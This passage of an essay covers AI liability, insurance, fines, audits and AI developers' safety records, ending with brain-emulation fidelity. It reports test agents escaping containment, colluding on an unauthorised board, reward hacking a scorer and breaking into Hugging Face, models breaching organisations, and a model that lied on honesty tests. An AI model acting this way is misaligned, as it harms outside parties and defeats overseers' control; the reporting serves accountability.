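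Under the ordinary rule of negligence, victims must also show that the company failed to take reasonable care. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes how heavy this burden can be. Courts often judge reasonable care by what the rest of the industry does, so if competition leads every developer to cut its testing from months to days, a few days may become the legal standard. Strict liability avoids this problem by making a company pay for the harm it causes even if it was careful, but victims still have to prove who caused the harm.

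A court also can't collect more than the company has. If a firm worth V causes harm H, the share of the harm it pays for can't exceed V ÷ H. A firm worth $500 billion that causes $5 trillion of harm pays for at most 10% of it.

Suppose a $1 billion safeguard would cut the chance of that disaster by 0.1 percentage points. It would prevent 0.001 × $5 trillion = $5 billion of expected harm. But the firm can lose only $500 billion, so the safeguard would save it an expected 0.001 × $500 billion = $500 million. That is half the safeguard's price, so the firm has no financial reason to pay for it. If the disaster would do $50 trillion of harm instead, the safeguard would prevent ten times as much expected harm but still save the firm only $500 million.

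On paper, Anthropic's value of $1.75 trillion would cover 35% of a $5 trillion disaster, but victims could collect less than that because most of the value is investors' expectation of future profits. The victims could claim the company's cash and equipment and whatever its models would sell for, while the shareholders would lose only their shares.

This limit affects how companies behave. In a 2019 article, Judson Boomhower studied what happened when Texas required oil and gas producers to obtain financial cover for environmental damage. About 5% of producers left the market immediately. Most of them were small, and they tended to have worse environmental records than those that stayed. Groundwater pollution fell sharply, and other environmental outcomes improved sharply too. The small producers had apparently been drilling partly because they could go bankrupt instead of paying for a clean-up.

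### Harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace

Many of the harms in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* would never reach a court. Bengio and colleagues discuss evidence that relying on AI can weaken people's skills. In one study of colonoscopies, doctors who had got used to AI assistance found precancerous growths in about 22% of the examinations they did without it, compared with 28% before they started using AI. A patient whose growth the doctor missed has no way of knowing that AI was the reason, so wouldn't think of suing its developer.

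Other harms are hard to trace to a particular company. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers can't recall open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and that users can remove their safeguards more easily. If scam victims can identify the model used in only one case in ten, its developer bears at most 10% of the harm, even if it pays in full for those cases.

Delay reduces the cost further. At an interest rate of 10%, a $1 billion claim due in 20 years costs a firm about $150 million today. If victims can also trace only one case in ten to the firm, the expected cost is $15 million, or 1.5% of the harm. The executives who made the decision will probably also have left by then.

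### What insurers cover

Insurance can make a company pay for the risk of an accident in advance. Suppose a small developer has $1 billion in assets and could cause an accident that does $2 billion of harm. A $30 million safeguard would cut the chance of the accident by 2 percentage points. The developer can lose only its $1 billion, so the safeguard reduces its expected loss by $20 million, and the developer doesn't buy it. But if the law requires $2 billion of insurance and the insurer prices the risk correctly, the safeguard lowers the premium by 0.02 × $2 billion = $40 million, which is $10 million more than the safeguard costs.

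The insurer has to notice the safeguard, though, and lower the premium for it. If careful and careless developers pay the same premium, the safeguard saves the developer nothing, compared with the $20 million it saved without insurance. Economists call this moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when somebody else bears the loss.

In 2026 most insurers weren't pricing AI risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) finds that most of this risk sits in "silent coverage", older policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. A company with such a policy can give an AI agent control of its accounts without paying a higher premium. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but in a separate survey only one business in five said it had a mature system for governing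 autonomous agents.

Insurers have begun to exclude AI from their policies. This puts the cost of accidents back on the companies that use AI, which may make them more careful, but it also means the insurer no longer has a financial reason to check their safeguards. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Some insurers advertise cover for false statements by a model or for a gradual decline in its performance, while others exclude generative AI from general liability policies. The comparison relies on insurers' public statements, so it doesn't show which claims they would pay.

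Leung and colleagues argue that the clearest new problem is the dependence of so many businesses on the same few models. Three providers account for over 80% of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% annual chance of a $10 million claim. If the accidents are unrelated, it pays about ten claims, or $100 million, in a typical year. If all its customers use one model and any fault hits them all at once, it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The average cost is the same, but the insurer must now have $10 billion available or exclude the risk.

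Trout and colleagues still think insurers could offer billions of dollars of AI cover by 2030 if they shared data on accidents and agreed on standards. For the worst disasters, such as attacks with biological weapons or a loss of control over AI, the group wants special institutions, possibly with government support. Several of its members work for insurers, which would gain from a larger market.

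### When insurance reduces harm

Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance makes an industry safer, despite moral hazard, only if companies would take too little care without it and insurers have both the means and the motive to change that.

He sees little room for improvement with everyday product faults, because customers already punish them, but much more with rare catastrophes that hurt outsiders. Preventing a catastrophe wins few customers, and rivals can copy safety research for free. One company's accident can also ruin the whole industry's reputation, which gives each company a reason to let the others pay for prevention. The fastest developer may also be the one that most underestimates the danger.

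Trout was surprised to find that bankruptcy wasn't the main problem. He asked whether developers could pay a $20 billion claim, his estimate of the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, while several start-ups probably couldn't. Anthropic, then worth about $60 billion, was a doubtful case, but by November 2026, $20 billion was little more than 1% of Anthropic's value. Because the $20 billion figure is based on what insurers can pay rather than how much harm AI can do, a developer that could pay it might still be unable to pay for a $5 trillion disaster.

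There is good evidence that insurers can reduce some risks. In a 2011 article, Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White studied leaks from underground fuel tanks. When a state closed its public clean-up fund and owners turned to private insurers, leaks fell by more than 20%. The insurers charged more for tanks that were likely to leak, so owners replaced or closed them.

The record in nuclear power is more mixed. American Nuclear Insurers employs engineers to inspect power plants and adjusts premiums based on what they find, but it also insured the Three Mile Island plant before the 1979 accident. After the accident, owners of nuclear plants created a body to inspect one another's plants and share lessons. They also formed a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, which covers only members of that body. Trout thinks mutuals prevent accidents better than other insurers because their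 customers pay for one another's mistakes.

Insurers do worse with harms that appear decades later. Asbestos claims arrived so late that some of the companies responsible no longer existed, so insurers could not raise their premiums. Insurers also struggle when criminals keep changing their methods. And if hiding a mistake costs less than preventing one, a liability insurer may help its customer hide it. Trout cites research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff which found that lawyers hired by cyber insurers hide damaging information after break-ins. This protects the customer in court but makes it harder for everyone to learn how to prevent future attacks.

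For frontier AI, Trout warns against making many companies buy about $100 million of cover for accidents of all kinds. Insurers would probably exclude catastrophes, and the largest developers would insure themselves through subsidiaries. He would instead require only the few leading developers to each carry at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, and ban them from using their own subsidiaries as insurers.

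Insurers told him they might charge 6–10% of the sum insured for a few hundred million dollars of cover. He expects them to refuse to cover much more than $500 million. He therefore wants governments to encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and to threaten to make insurers create a joint pool if the developers don't.

At an annual premium of 10% of the amount insured, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, only slightly more than Anthropic took in on an average day in the third quarter of 2026. The premium alone would barely affect its decisions. The insurer's inspections could matter much more, especially if the law required insurance before a model's release, because the insurer could then delay the release by refusing cover.

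A mutual's owners would have mixed motives for using that power. A careful developer would want strict inspections, since it would help pay for a rival's accident. But if all the owners were in a hurry, they could agree on easy standards. The nuclear industry formed its mutual only after an accident frightened its members. Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, although he says it didn't fund the paper.

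### Fines and audits

A regulator can fine a company for breaking a safety rule before anybody is hurt, so it doesn't have to trace harm to the company. Under the European Union's AI Act, the maximum fine for developers of general-purpose models is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026.

If Anthropic's fourth quarter matches its third, its turnover for 2026 will be about $50 billion, and the largest possible fine will be about $1.5 billion. That fine is roughly eight days' revenue at the third-quarter pace and less than 0.1% of the company's value. Suppose a developer could earn an extra $3 billion by breaking a rule and releasing a model early. The fine wouldn't deter it even if the Commission were certain to impose it. If the chance of a fine were one in five, the expected cost would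 be $300 million.

The Commission's stronger power is to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. A developer would then lose its European sales of the model for as long as the order lasted. But the Commission might hesitate to use this power on a model that thousands of European businesses rely on.

New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). It requires large developers to publish their safety rules and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Anthropic took in $3 million about every 23 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The incident reports will probably matter more than the fines, because customers and insurers could use the reports to see which developers have accidents.

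Illinois has passed a law that requires audits of frontier developers. An audit doesn't directly make a company pay for harm, but if the auditor is honest, it can help buyers recognise a safer product, insurers set a fair premium and victims prove negligence.

In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested how to get honest pollution audits of industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. The plants normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true level was above it. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution.

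Lawmakers could use the same design for AI audits. But a model's safety is harder to measure than smoke, and a second auditor might honestly disagree with the first.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence contains no fines. Donald Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The agreement is voluntary, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), and it sets out four layers of checks:

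1. They will monitor their models during training and use for dangerous capabilities, and make sure the models don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team will check that these controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator will check the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board will receive both sets of findings and oversee the repairs.

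These checks could catch honest mistakes, and a director who has read a bad report can't easily claim later that she didn't know. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the agreement names no common auditor and sets no single testing method. Each company can therefore choose an auditor it expects to be lenient, the same arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks*. The Accord's text says its measures could eventually become law, but it could have some legal effect even before then. American regulators can act against companies that deceive the public, so a signatory that falsely claimed to have been audited would risk such action. A court might also treat the agreed checks as the standard of reasonable care. However, the companies will set the detailed standards themselves, and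 low standards would make negligence harder to prove against any of them.

### Lobbying and the advantage of incumbents

Companies also try to influence the laws that would hold them responsible for harm. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and undergo yearly audits, and would have let the attorney general sue them. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes and, after getting many of them, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed the bill.

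Some of the lobbying contradicts what companies say in public. TIME reported in 2023 that OpenAI had pressed the European Union to weaken parts of its AI Act while Sam Altman was calling for regulation around the world. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state rules, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of the RAISE Act. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in February 2026.

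The RAISE Act became much weaker before it became law. The version New York's legislature passed in June 2025 allowed fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the final version cut these to $1 million and $3 million. The governor negotiated the changes while technology companies were lobbying her, though this doesn't prove that the lobbying caused the cut.

Reuters reported that by September 2026 OpenAI was calling for mandatory national safety rules. It may have changed its mind after its own agents attacked Hugging Face. A national law would also bind its rivals, and could replace stricter state laws if Congress wrote it that way.

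Strict rules can help large companies by burdening small ones. A $10 million audit would take 0.02% of the revenue of a company that earns $50 billion a year, but 20% of the revenue of one that earns $50 million. The European fines can also be proportionally larger for small companies. A developer with a turnover of €100 million could be fined €15 million, or 15% of its turnover, while the limit for a very large company is 3%. The Commission must keep its fines proportionate, but a small company's investors may still worry about the maximum.

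Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% just after enforcement of the GDPR, Europe's privacy law, began in 2018. The market for those suppliers became 17% more concentrated, and Google gained relative to its smaller competitors.

Entrenching the leading firms is bad for prices and choice, but it could reduce the danger from racing. In Gan's model, catastrophe is more likely with four competing labs than with three. The small oil producers that left in Boomhower's study also tended to pollute more than those that stayed, so a rule that drives out small firms isn't necessarily a failure. That depends on whether they leave because compliance has high fixed costs or because they could never have paid for the damage they might cause.

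Lawmakers can exempt small companies, as New York does with developers below a revenue threshold. But a start-up with little revenue could still train a dangerous model, and it would have the fewest assets to pay its victims. An exemption based on what a model can do would avoid this problem, provided somebody tests the model before exempting it.

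## What the safety records of AI companies show

Customers, insurers and lawmakers can reward a careful AI developer only if they can tell it from a careless one. Safety records should help them do that, and should also show whether writing a public purpose into a company's legal structure makes a difference. Anthropic and OpenAI have done this, while Google and Meta have not. xAI began as a public benefit corporation, but CNBC reported in 2025 that it had dropped that status. If these structures work, Anthropic and OpenAI should have better safety records than the others.

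Outsiders can look at a company's published safety policies, the promises it has kept, its models' test results and its accidents. Policies are the easiest to collect, but a company can publish a good policy and ignore it.

### Grades from the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine AI companies. The institute is a non-profit that tries to reduce large-scale risks from new technology. Its staff gathered public evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026 and surveyed the companies, five of which responded. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then graded the companies from A to F in six areas. Each expert decided how much each indicator mattered, and the institute averaged their grades. The table shows the grades overall and in three of the six areas.

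| Company | Overall grade (score out of 4.3) | Risk assessment | Current harms | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | F |
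| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

The two public benefit corporations took the top two places, which would happen one time in 36 if the order were random. But the index grades companies partly on their legal structure, so a company gets some credit just for having a public purpose. It also gives credit for publishing policies, signing voluntary agreements and answering the institute's own survey.

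A rough check is to leave out governance, safety frameworks and information sharing, the three areas that depend most on structure and documents. The letter grades in the other three areas average 2.1 for Anthropic, 1.9 for OpenAI and 1.8 for Google DeepMind. Anthropic still leads, but its lead over OpenAI is only about half as large. Google DeepMind, which belongs to an ordinary company, is almost level with OpenAI.

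The grades for current harms come closest to measuring results, because they include models' scores on safety tests and the companies' records of serious incidents. Z.ai and Alibaba got better grades than Meta for current harms but worse grades for governance.

Anthropic had the best grade for current harms, but the reviewers criticised its "questionable military engagements". Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude without restrictions. Yet when journalists asked Amodei about Claude's possible role in an attack that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he didn't know how the military had used it, but that the use didn't break Anthropic's rules because a human had made the final decision. A company can therefore keep to its stated limits without knowing how its product was used.

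Even the best companies did badly. None got more than a D+ for existential safety, which covers their plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The institute stopped collecting evidence before the accidents that came to light in July.

### Promises to the White House

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments on safety, security and public trust, and Apple joined them in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect threats from insiders. Two researchers separately answered every question for all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The whole team then settled the disagreements between the two researchers.

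The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%.

OpenAI therefore got one more "yes" than Anthropic and three more than Microsoft. These gaps are small compared with the uncertainty in the scoring, since the two researchers initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 answers, or about seven per company. The study gives little reason to think that Anthropic and OpenAI kept their promises better than Google and Microsoft did.

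A "no" meant only that the researchers had found no public evidence, so a company might have kept the promise in private. Some of the "yes" answers were also easy to get. Companies that don't generate audio or images with AI got credit for keeping the promise to label them. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some abuse.

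Companies scored an average of 17% on protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model) from theft. This was one of the worst results, and 11 companies scored zero. These low scores may partly reflect sensible secrecy, because describing their defences in detail could help thieves.

The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' existing practices fitted the promises better. If so, a company may have scored high because it was already doing what it promised, rather than because the promise changed its behaviour.

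### Breaking a rule or rewriting it

Companies' safety frameworks should be easier to check than the promises they made to the White House, because companies write the frameworks for their own models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

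A company that matched the best performer on each criterion would score 54%. If a race to the top were working well, companies should have moved closer to that figure. Stelling and colleagues work in risk management at SaferAI, which also supplied evidence for the Future of Life Institute's index. The two rankings therefore aren't independent, so their agreement that Anthropic leads is weaker confirmation than it seems.

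Both studies of frameworks and promises rely on documents, so they can't show whether a company follows its rules when a product is ready to sell. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, looks for such cases. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes three alleged breaches:

- OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and rated its hacking ability as "High". Critics said this rating required safeguards against the model acting against its users' intentions. OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguous and meant to require them only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which OpenAI admitted it had no robust way to measure.
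- Google's framework requires new safety evaluations when a model becomes much more capable. In February 2026 Google updated a version of Gemini 3, whose score on a reasoning test was more than double that of Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said that its existing evaluations still applied, then that it had carried out additional ones.
- xAI promised not to release a model that lied more than half the time on a particular honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that lied 72% of the time. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding.

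Gallagher is openly critical of the companies, and the OpenAI and Google cases depend on how one reads their rules. The xAI case is harder to excuse because the company had set a clear numerical limit and exceeded it within days.

Anthropic isn't on this list, but it dropped its promise to pause in the same month as the OpenAI and Google releases. A company can avoid breaking any promise by withdrawing each one before keeping it would hurt its business. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Under the old rules, admitting that a model was dangerous could have forced the company to slow down while its competitors continued. Karnofsky didn't think Anthropic had judged unreasonably under this pressure. But his account is direct evidence, from someone with reason to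 defend the company, that commercial rivalry affected its safety assessments or at least threatened to.

Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, measured how companies rewrite their frameworks by comparing 12 pairs of successive versions from seven companies. Leaving aside new commitments, 75% of the significant changes weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework. I've combined the counts for the four largest American developers with published summaries of their changes:

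| Company | Revisions counted | Changes to existing commitments | Share that weakened, removed or moved them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 | 117 | 88% |
| OpenAI | 1 | 32 | 94% |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 40 | 58% |
| Meta | 1 | 24 | 46% |

The two companies with a public purpose weakened their promises most, although their structures should have the opposite effect. However, a company that starts with more demanding rules has more to weaken. Anthropic's first framework contained 73 commitments, while the earliest Google DeepMind version in the comparison had 33. Even after Anthropic rewrote its framework, the Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave the company the best grade for safety frameworks, a B-.

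Companies often don't make these changes clear. In 64% of cases, a company's account of its revision left out the change or described it too vaguely for a reader to know what had happened. In 30% of cases, it left out the change entirely. Companies failed to identify 70% of weakened commitments, compared with 52% of strengthened ones. For example, Google DeepMind had a threshold for AI that substantially speeds up AI research, such as by doubling the 2020–2024 pace. It removed the number and dates, then announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

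Zhu doesn't claim that the companies meant to hide anything, since staff who write a summary may focus on what they added. Claude models did the first round of coding and the reliability checks, and no second person coded the changes independently. A weaker document doesn't prove that the company became less careful in practice.

### Different tests, different winners

Tests of the models themselves avoid some of these problems. In December 2026, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, launched a public tracker with 17 tests. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives some of the results.

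One test measured how often models cheat by using a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and two Anthropic models 4.1%, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These results fit the idea that companies with a public purpose make safer products.

Another test measured how easily attackers could take control of a model by hiding instructions in material it reads. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best, with attackers succeeding within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time, and Anthropic's models were close behind. A different Google model was among the worst on another test, but the gap may reflect the difference between a flagship and a cheaper product more than Google's ethics.

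Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself and controls the findings. But its co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, also chairs OpenAI's safety committee, as Stokel-Walker notes. This connection is a reason for someone else to repeat the test, though it doesn't mean OpenAI's good result is false.

### Models that broke out of their tests

The accidents of 2026 are a harder test of the companies, because they happened despite the published policies. In July OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, mainly an unreleased research model. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the models had reduced safeguards and were supposed to have no internet access. They reached the internet anyway and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's.

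About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, wrote that they found a way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept the cheat. AFP reported that nearly 700 of them took part in the attack. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Like the models that learned to flatter users for approval, these agents were trying to score well.

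Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew it was responsible. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI (2026) published its first statement on 21 July, eight days after the attack ended.

OpenAI acted quickly once it knew, but it could have known much earlier. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour behind the attack had appeared in the company's research systems in May. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping from their tests.

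OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* lists the changes the company is making. It is tightening network access, testing its own security more often, monitoring the reasoning that models write out as they work, centralizing its incident response, and changing how it trains models. These measures either weren't all in place or weren't enough to prevent the second escape, on 20 September.

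Anthropic had similar accidents. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during cybersecurity tests it had set up incorrectly, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The earliest incident was in April, at least three months before the disclosure. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case. Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training.

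The two companies with the best grades in the index both let models attack outsiders within a few months. A public purpose doesn't guarantee good containment, but these cases don't show that other companies are safer.

### Why the companies are hard to compare

Companies that look harder for accidents and report them honestly can appear more dangerous than those that don't. Suppose one developer has four accidents, notices three and publishes all three. Another has ten, notices two and publishes both. The first developer had fewer than half as many accidents, but its public record lists one more.

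Companies also run different numbers of risky tests. A developer that tests its models' hacking skills every day has more chances of an accident than one that barely tests them, but the second may release a dangerous model without realising it. To compare their safety records, outsiders would need to know the number of accidents per test and how dangerous each test was.

With so few frontier developers, it is hard to separate the effect of legal structure from that of other factors. Anthropic and OpenAI are also American and rich, and they employ many researchers who have worried about AI for years. Founders who care about safety may also be more likely to choose a public-interest structure. If their companies then behave better, the founders' attitudes alone could be the reason.

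Every frontier AI developer sells something, so there is no noncommercial one to compare them with. Other fields suggest that a noncommercial developer would have accidents too. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention has no shareholders or competitors, but in 2014 one of its laboratories sent colleagues anthrax samples that staff wrongly believed were dead, potentially exposing dozens of employees.

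Embedded evaluators could count accidents in the same way at several companies. According to thezvi's *AI #197*, OpenAI had announced by December 2026 that it would allow at least some form of embedded evaluators. These evaluators would make companies easier to compare if they could publish their findings without the company's approval.

### Haste or honest error

The safeguard rule predicts faults like weak containment, because much of the harm falls on outsiders. OpenAI's technical report concludes that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the Hugging Face incident as unsafe. The company thus had a useful safeguard but hadn't fully applied it to its research, where no customer would notice the difference. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), an analysis by a security research firm, also points to significant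 gaps in monitoring and governance.

But OpenAI's agents broke into its own systems as well, so even a selfish company had good reason to contain them. OpenAI's managers may simply have underestimated the danger. The company concluded that the incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security. That is plausible, because the agents ignored the limits of their task, but it draws attention away from the managers who decided how closely to watch them.

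The independent investigation can't settle this. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, to examine only the events of 7–13 July. This left out the earlier weeks, when OpenAI missed the warning signs. Those weeks matter most for judging whether the company was in too much of a hurry. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices over a total of six days. They studied how the agents behaved, so their report supports the view that the agents were trying to beat a test but isn't evidence about the managers' motives.

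METR has since called for deeper investigations. According to The Decoder, these could take weeks or months and would try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the developer's remedies addressed the cause. To find out whether haste was to blame, investigators would also need to know who received the early warnings, what the developer would have lost by stopping the tests, and whether a deadline affected the decision to continue.

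Anthropic says its tests were badly configured, which suggests simple error, but this is the company's own account, and people make more configuration mistakes when they are in a hurry. If Anthropic published how long its staff had to prepare each test and whether anyone had asked for more time, outsiders could begin to judge whether haste contributed.

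## How commercial pressure would affect the quality of brain emulations

Commercial pressure could reduce a brain emulation's fidelity, which is how closely it matches the original brain in its inner activity and behaviour. Fidelity costs money at every stage, so a company can save money at any stage by accepting less of it. The resulting flaws could be harder to notice than an AI agent breaking into another company's computers. For instance, an emulation might forget a childhood friend or lose its temper slightly more often than the original person did.

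### Where a company could save money

The most likely way to make an emulation destroys the brain. Technicians preserve the brain with chemicals, cut it into extremely thin slices and image each slice under a microscope. Software reconstructs the wiring by tracing each neuron from one image to the next. Modellers then write equations for how the neurons and synapses (the connections between neurons) behave, and a computer runs them.

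Electron microscopes show the shape of a synapse but not which receptor proteins it contains. Fluorescent dyes can reveal some of the proteins, but each extra round of staining and imaging adds to the cost. A company might skip a round because nobody has shown that those proteins matter. If researchers discover years later that the proteins do matter, the company can't scan the brain again.

Reconstruction is expensive because software makes mistakes when it traces neurons. Experts working on one cubic millimetre of human brain tissue spent more than 3.5 hours per neuron correcting these mistakes. At that rate, checking all 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take about 300 billion hours, so a company would have to rely on software for nearly all of the work.

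A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses, so software that misses 1% of them leaves out 1.7 trillion. Synapses probably store memories, so Linssen and Koene (2025) warn in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* that such gaps could erase or distort memories, as amnesia does. The longer the software runs, the more slowly it finds the missing synapses, and the company building the emulation has to decide when to stop.

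Modellers can save money by simplifying the neurons. A detailed model divides a neuron into thousands of compartments and calculates the voltage in each. Merging compartments makes the model cheaper to run, but it becomes less accurate as more are merged, and there is no established rule for how many are enough.

Modellers can also leave out chemistry. Linssen and Koene give the example of a gene for a protein that breaks down dopamine, a chemical messenger. Common variants of this gene are associated with differences in working memory. Hundreds of genetic differences are associated with intelligence, each with a tiny effect. A model that omits many details, each seemingly unimportant, could likewise end up noticeably different from the original person.

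### The cost of a shorter time step

A computer has to simulate a brain in small time steps rather than continuously, calculating the state of every neuron at each step. Halving the length of the steps usually doubles the computation, because the computer has to calculate twice as many of them.

Suppose a neuron's voltage fades at a rate that should leave 36.8% of it after 10 milliseconds. The simplest method subtracts a fixed fraction of the remaining voltage at each step. With a step of Δt milliseconds, the fraction is Δt ÷ 10, so the calculated share left after 10 milliseconds is

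(1 − Δt ÷ 10)^(10 ÷ Δt).

| Time step (Δt) | Calculations needed | Voltage left (correct answer: 36.8%) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | 10 | 34.9% | 5.2% |
| 0.5 milliseconds | 20 | 35.8% | 2.6% |
| 0.25 milliseconds | 40 | 36.3% | 1.3% |

Halving a simulation's time step doubles the computation but only halves the error. More sophisticated methods are more accurate with the same time step, but its length still matters in a large network. Linssen and Koene note that too long a time step can make simulated neurons fire in unison when they shouldn't.

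Storing numbers less precisely also saves money. Computers often use 64 bits for a number, while some brain models use 8 or fewer. If an emulation stored only one number for each of 170 trillion synapses, switching from 64 bits to 8 would cut the memory it needs from about 1,360 terabytes to 170.

A synapse strength stored as an 8-bit number can take only 256 values. Suppose an experience should strengthen a synapse by a tenth of the gap between two values. If the computer always rounds to the nearest value, the synapse returns to its old strength, and the emulation could repeat the experience a thousand times without learning from it. Rounding up at random one time in ten would make the average change correct, but the company would first have to notice the problem.

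### How to test a copy

Linssen and Koene work for the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation. They want developers to choose among these compromises by testing how well the emulation's brain activity and behaviour match the original person's.

Tests of brain activity compare measures such as how often neurons fire, how long they pause between firings and which fire together. Behavioural tests cover skills such as memory, language, planning and social understanding. In one common memory test, a person sees a series of letters and has to decide whether each matches the one shown, for example, three places earlier. Testers could also ask about personal memories or professional expertise.

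A faithful emulation should match the original person, so if the person had dyslexia, the emulation should have it too. If the person scored 60 on a memory test, an emulation that scores 58 is more faithful than one that scores 90, but the company may find the higher-scoring one easier to sell.

Scientists have used many of these tests for decades, but they haven't agreed on which ones an emulation should take or what score is good enough. Linssen and Koene consider even a comprehensive set of tests necessary but not sufficient. A company that knows the tests in advance could also adjust its emulations to pass without making them more faithful in other ways.

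Tests of personal memories could easily miss a loss. Suppose an emulation has lost 2% of the original person's memories at random. If testers ask about 50 of them, the chance that they find nothing missing is 0.98^50, or about 36%. They would need to ask about 149 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one gap. They would also have to question the person before the scan, since living people forget things too.

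### Why customers may not notice a bad copy

The fidelity of a brain emulation is hard to check. The scan has destroyed the original brain, so nobody can question that person again, and the emulation can't compare itself with its former self. If it has lost every memory of a holiday in Portugal, it won't notice that anything is missing until somebody mentions the trip, and it may then assume that this is ordinary forgetting.

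Friends and relatives could notice larger changes. But Linssen and Koene expect a person's needs and goals to change after being uploaded, even if the emulation is accurate, so a company could blame a client's new coldness on the shock of losing a body. Linssen and Koene suggest giving the first tests straight after the upload, before such changes build up.

Early tests wouldn't catch every fault. Scientists understand how a neuron responds over milliseconds much better than how its connections change over days. An emulation with slightly wrong learning rules might pass all its tests in the first week, then become a different person over the next year.

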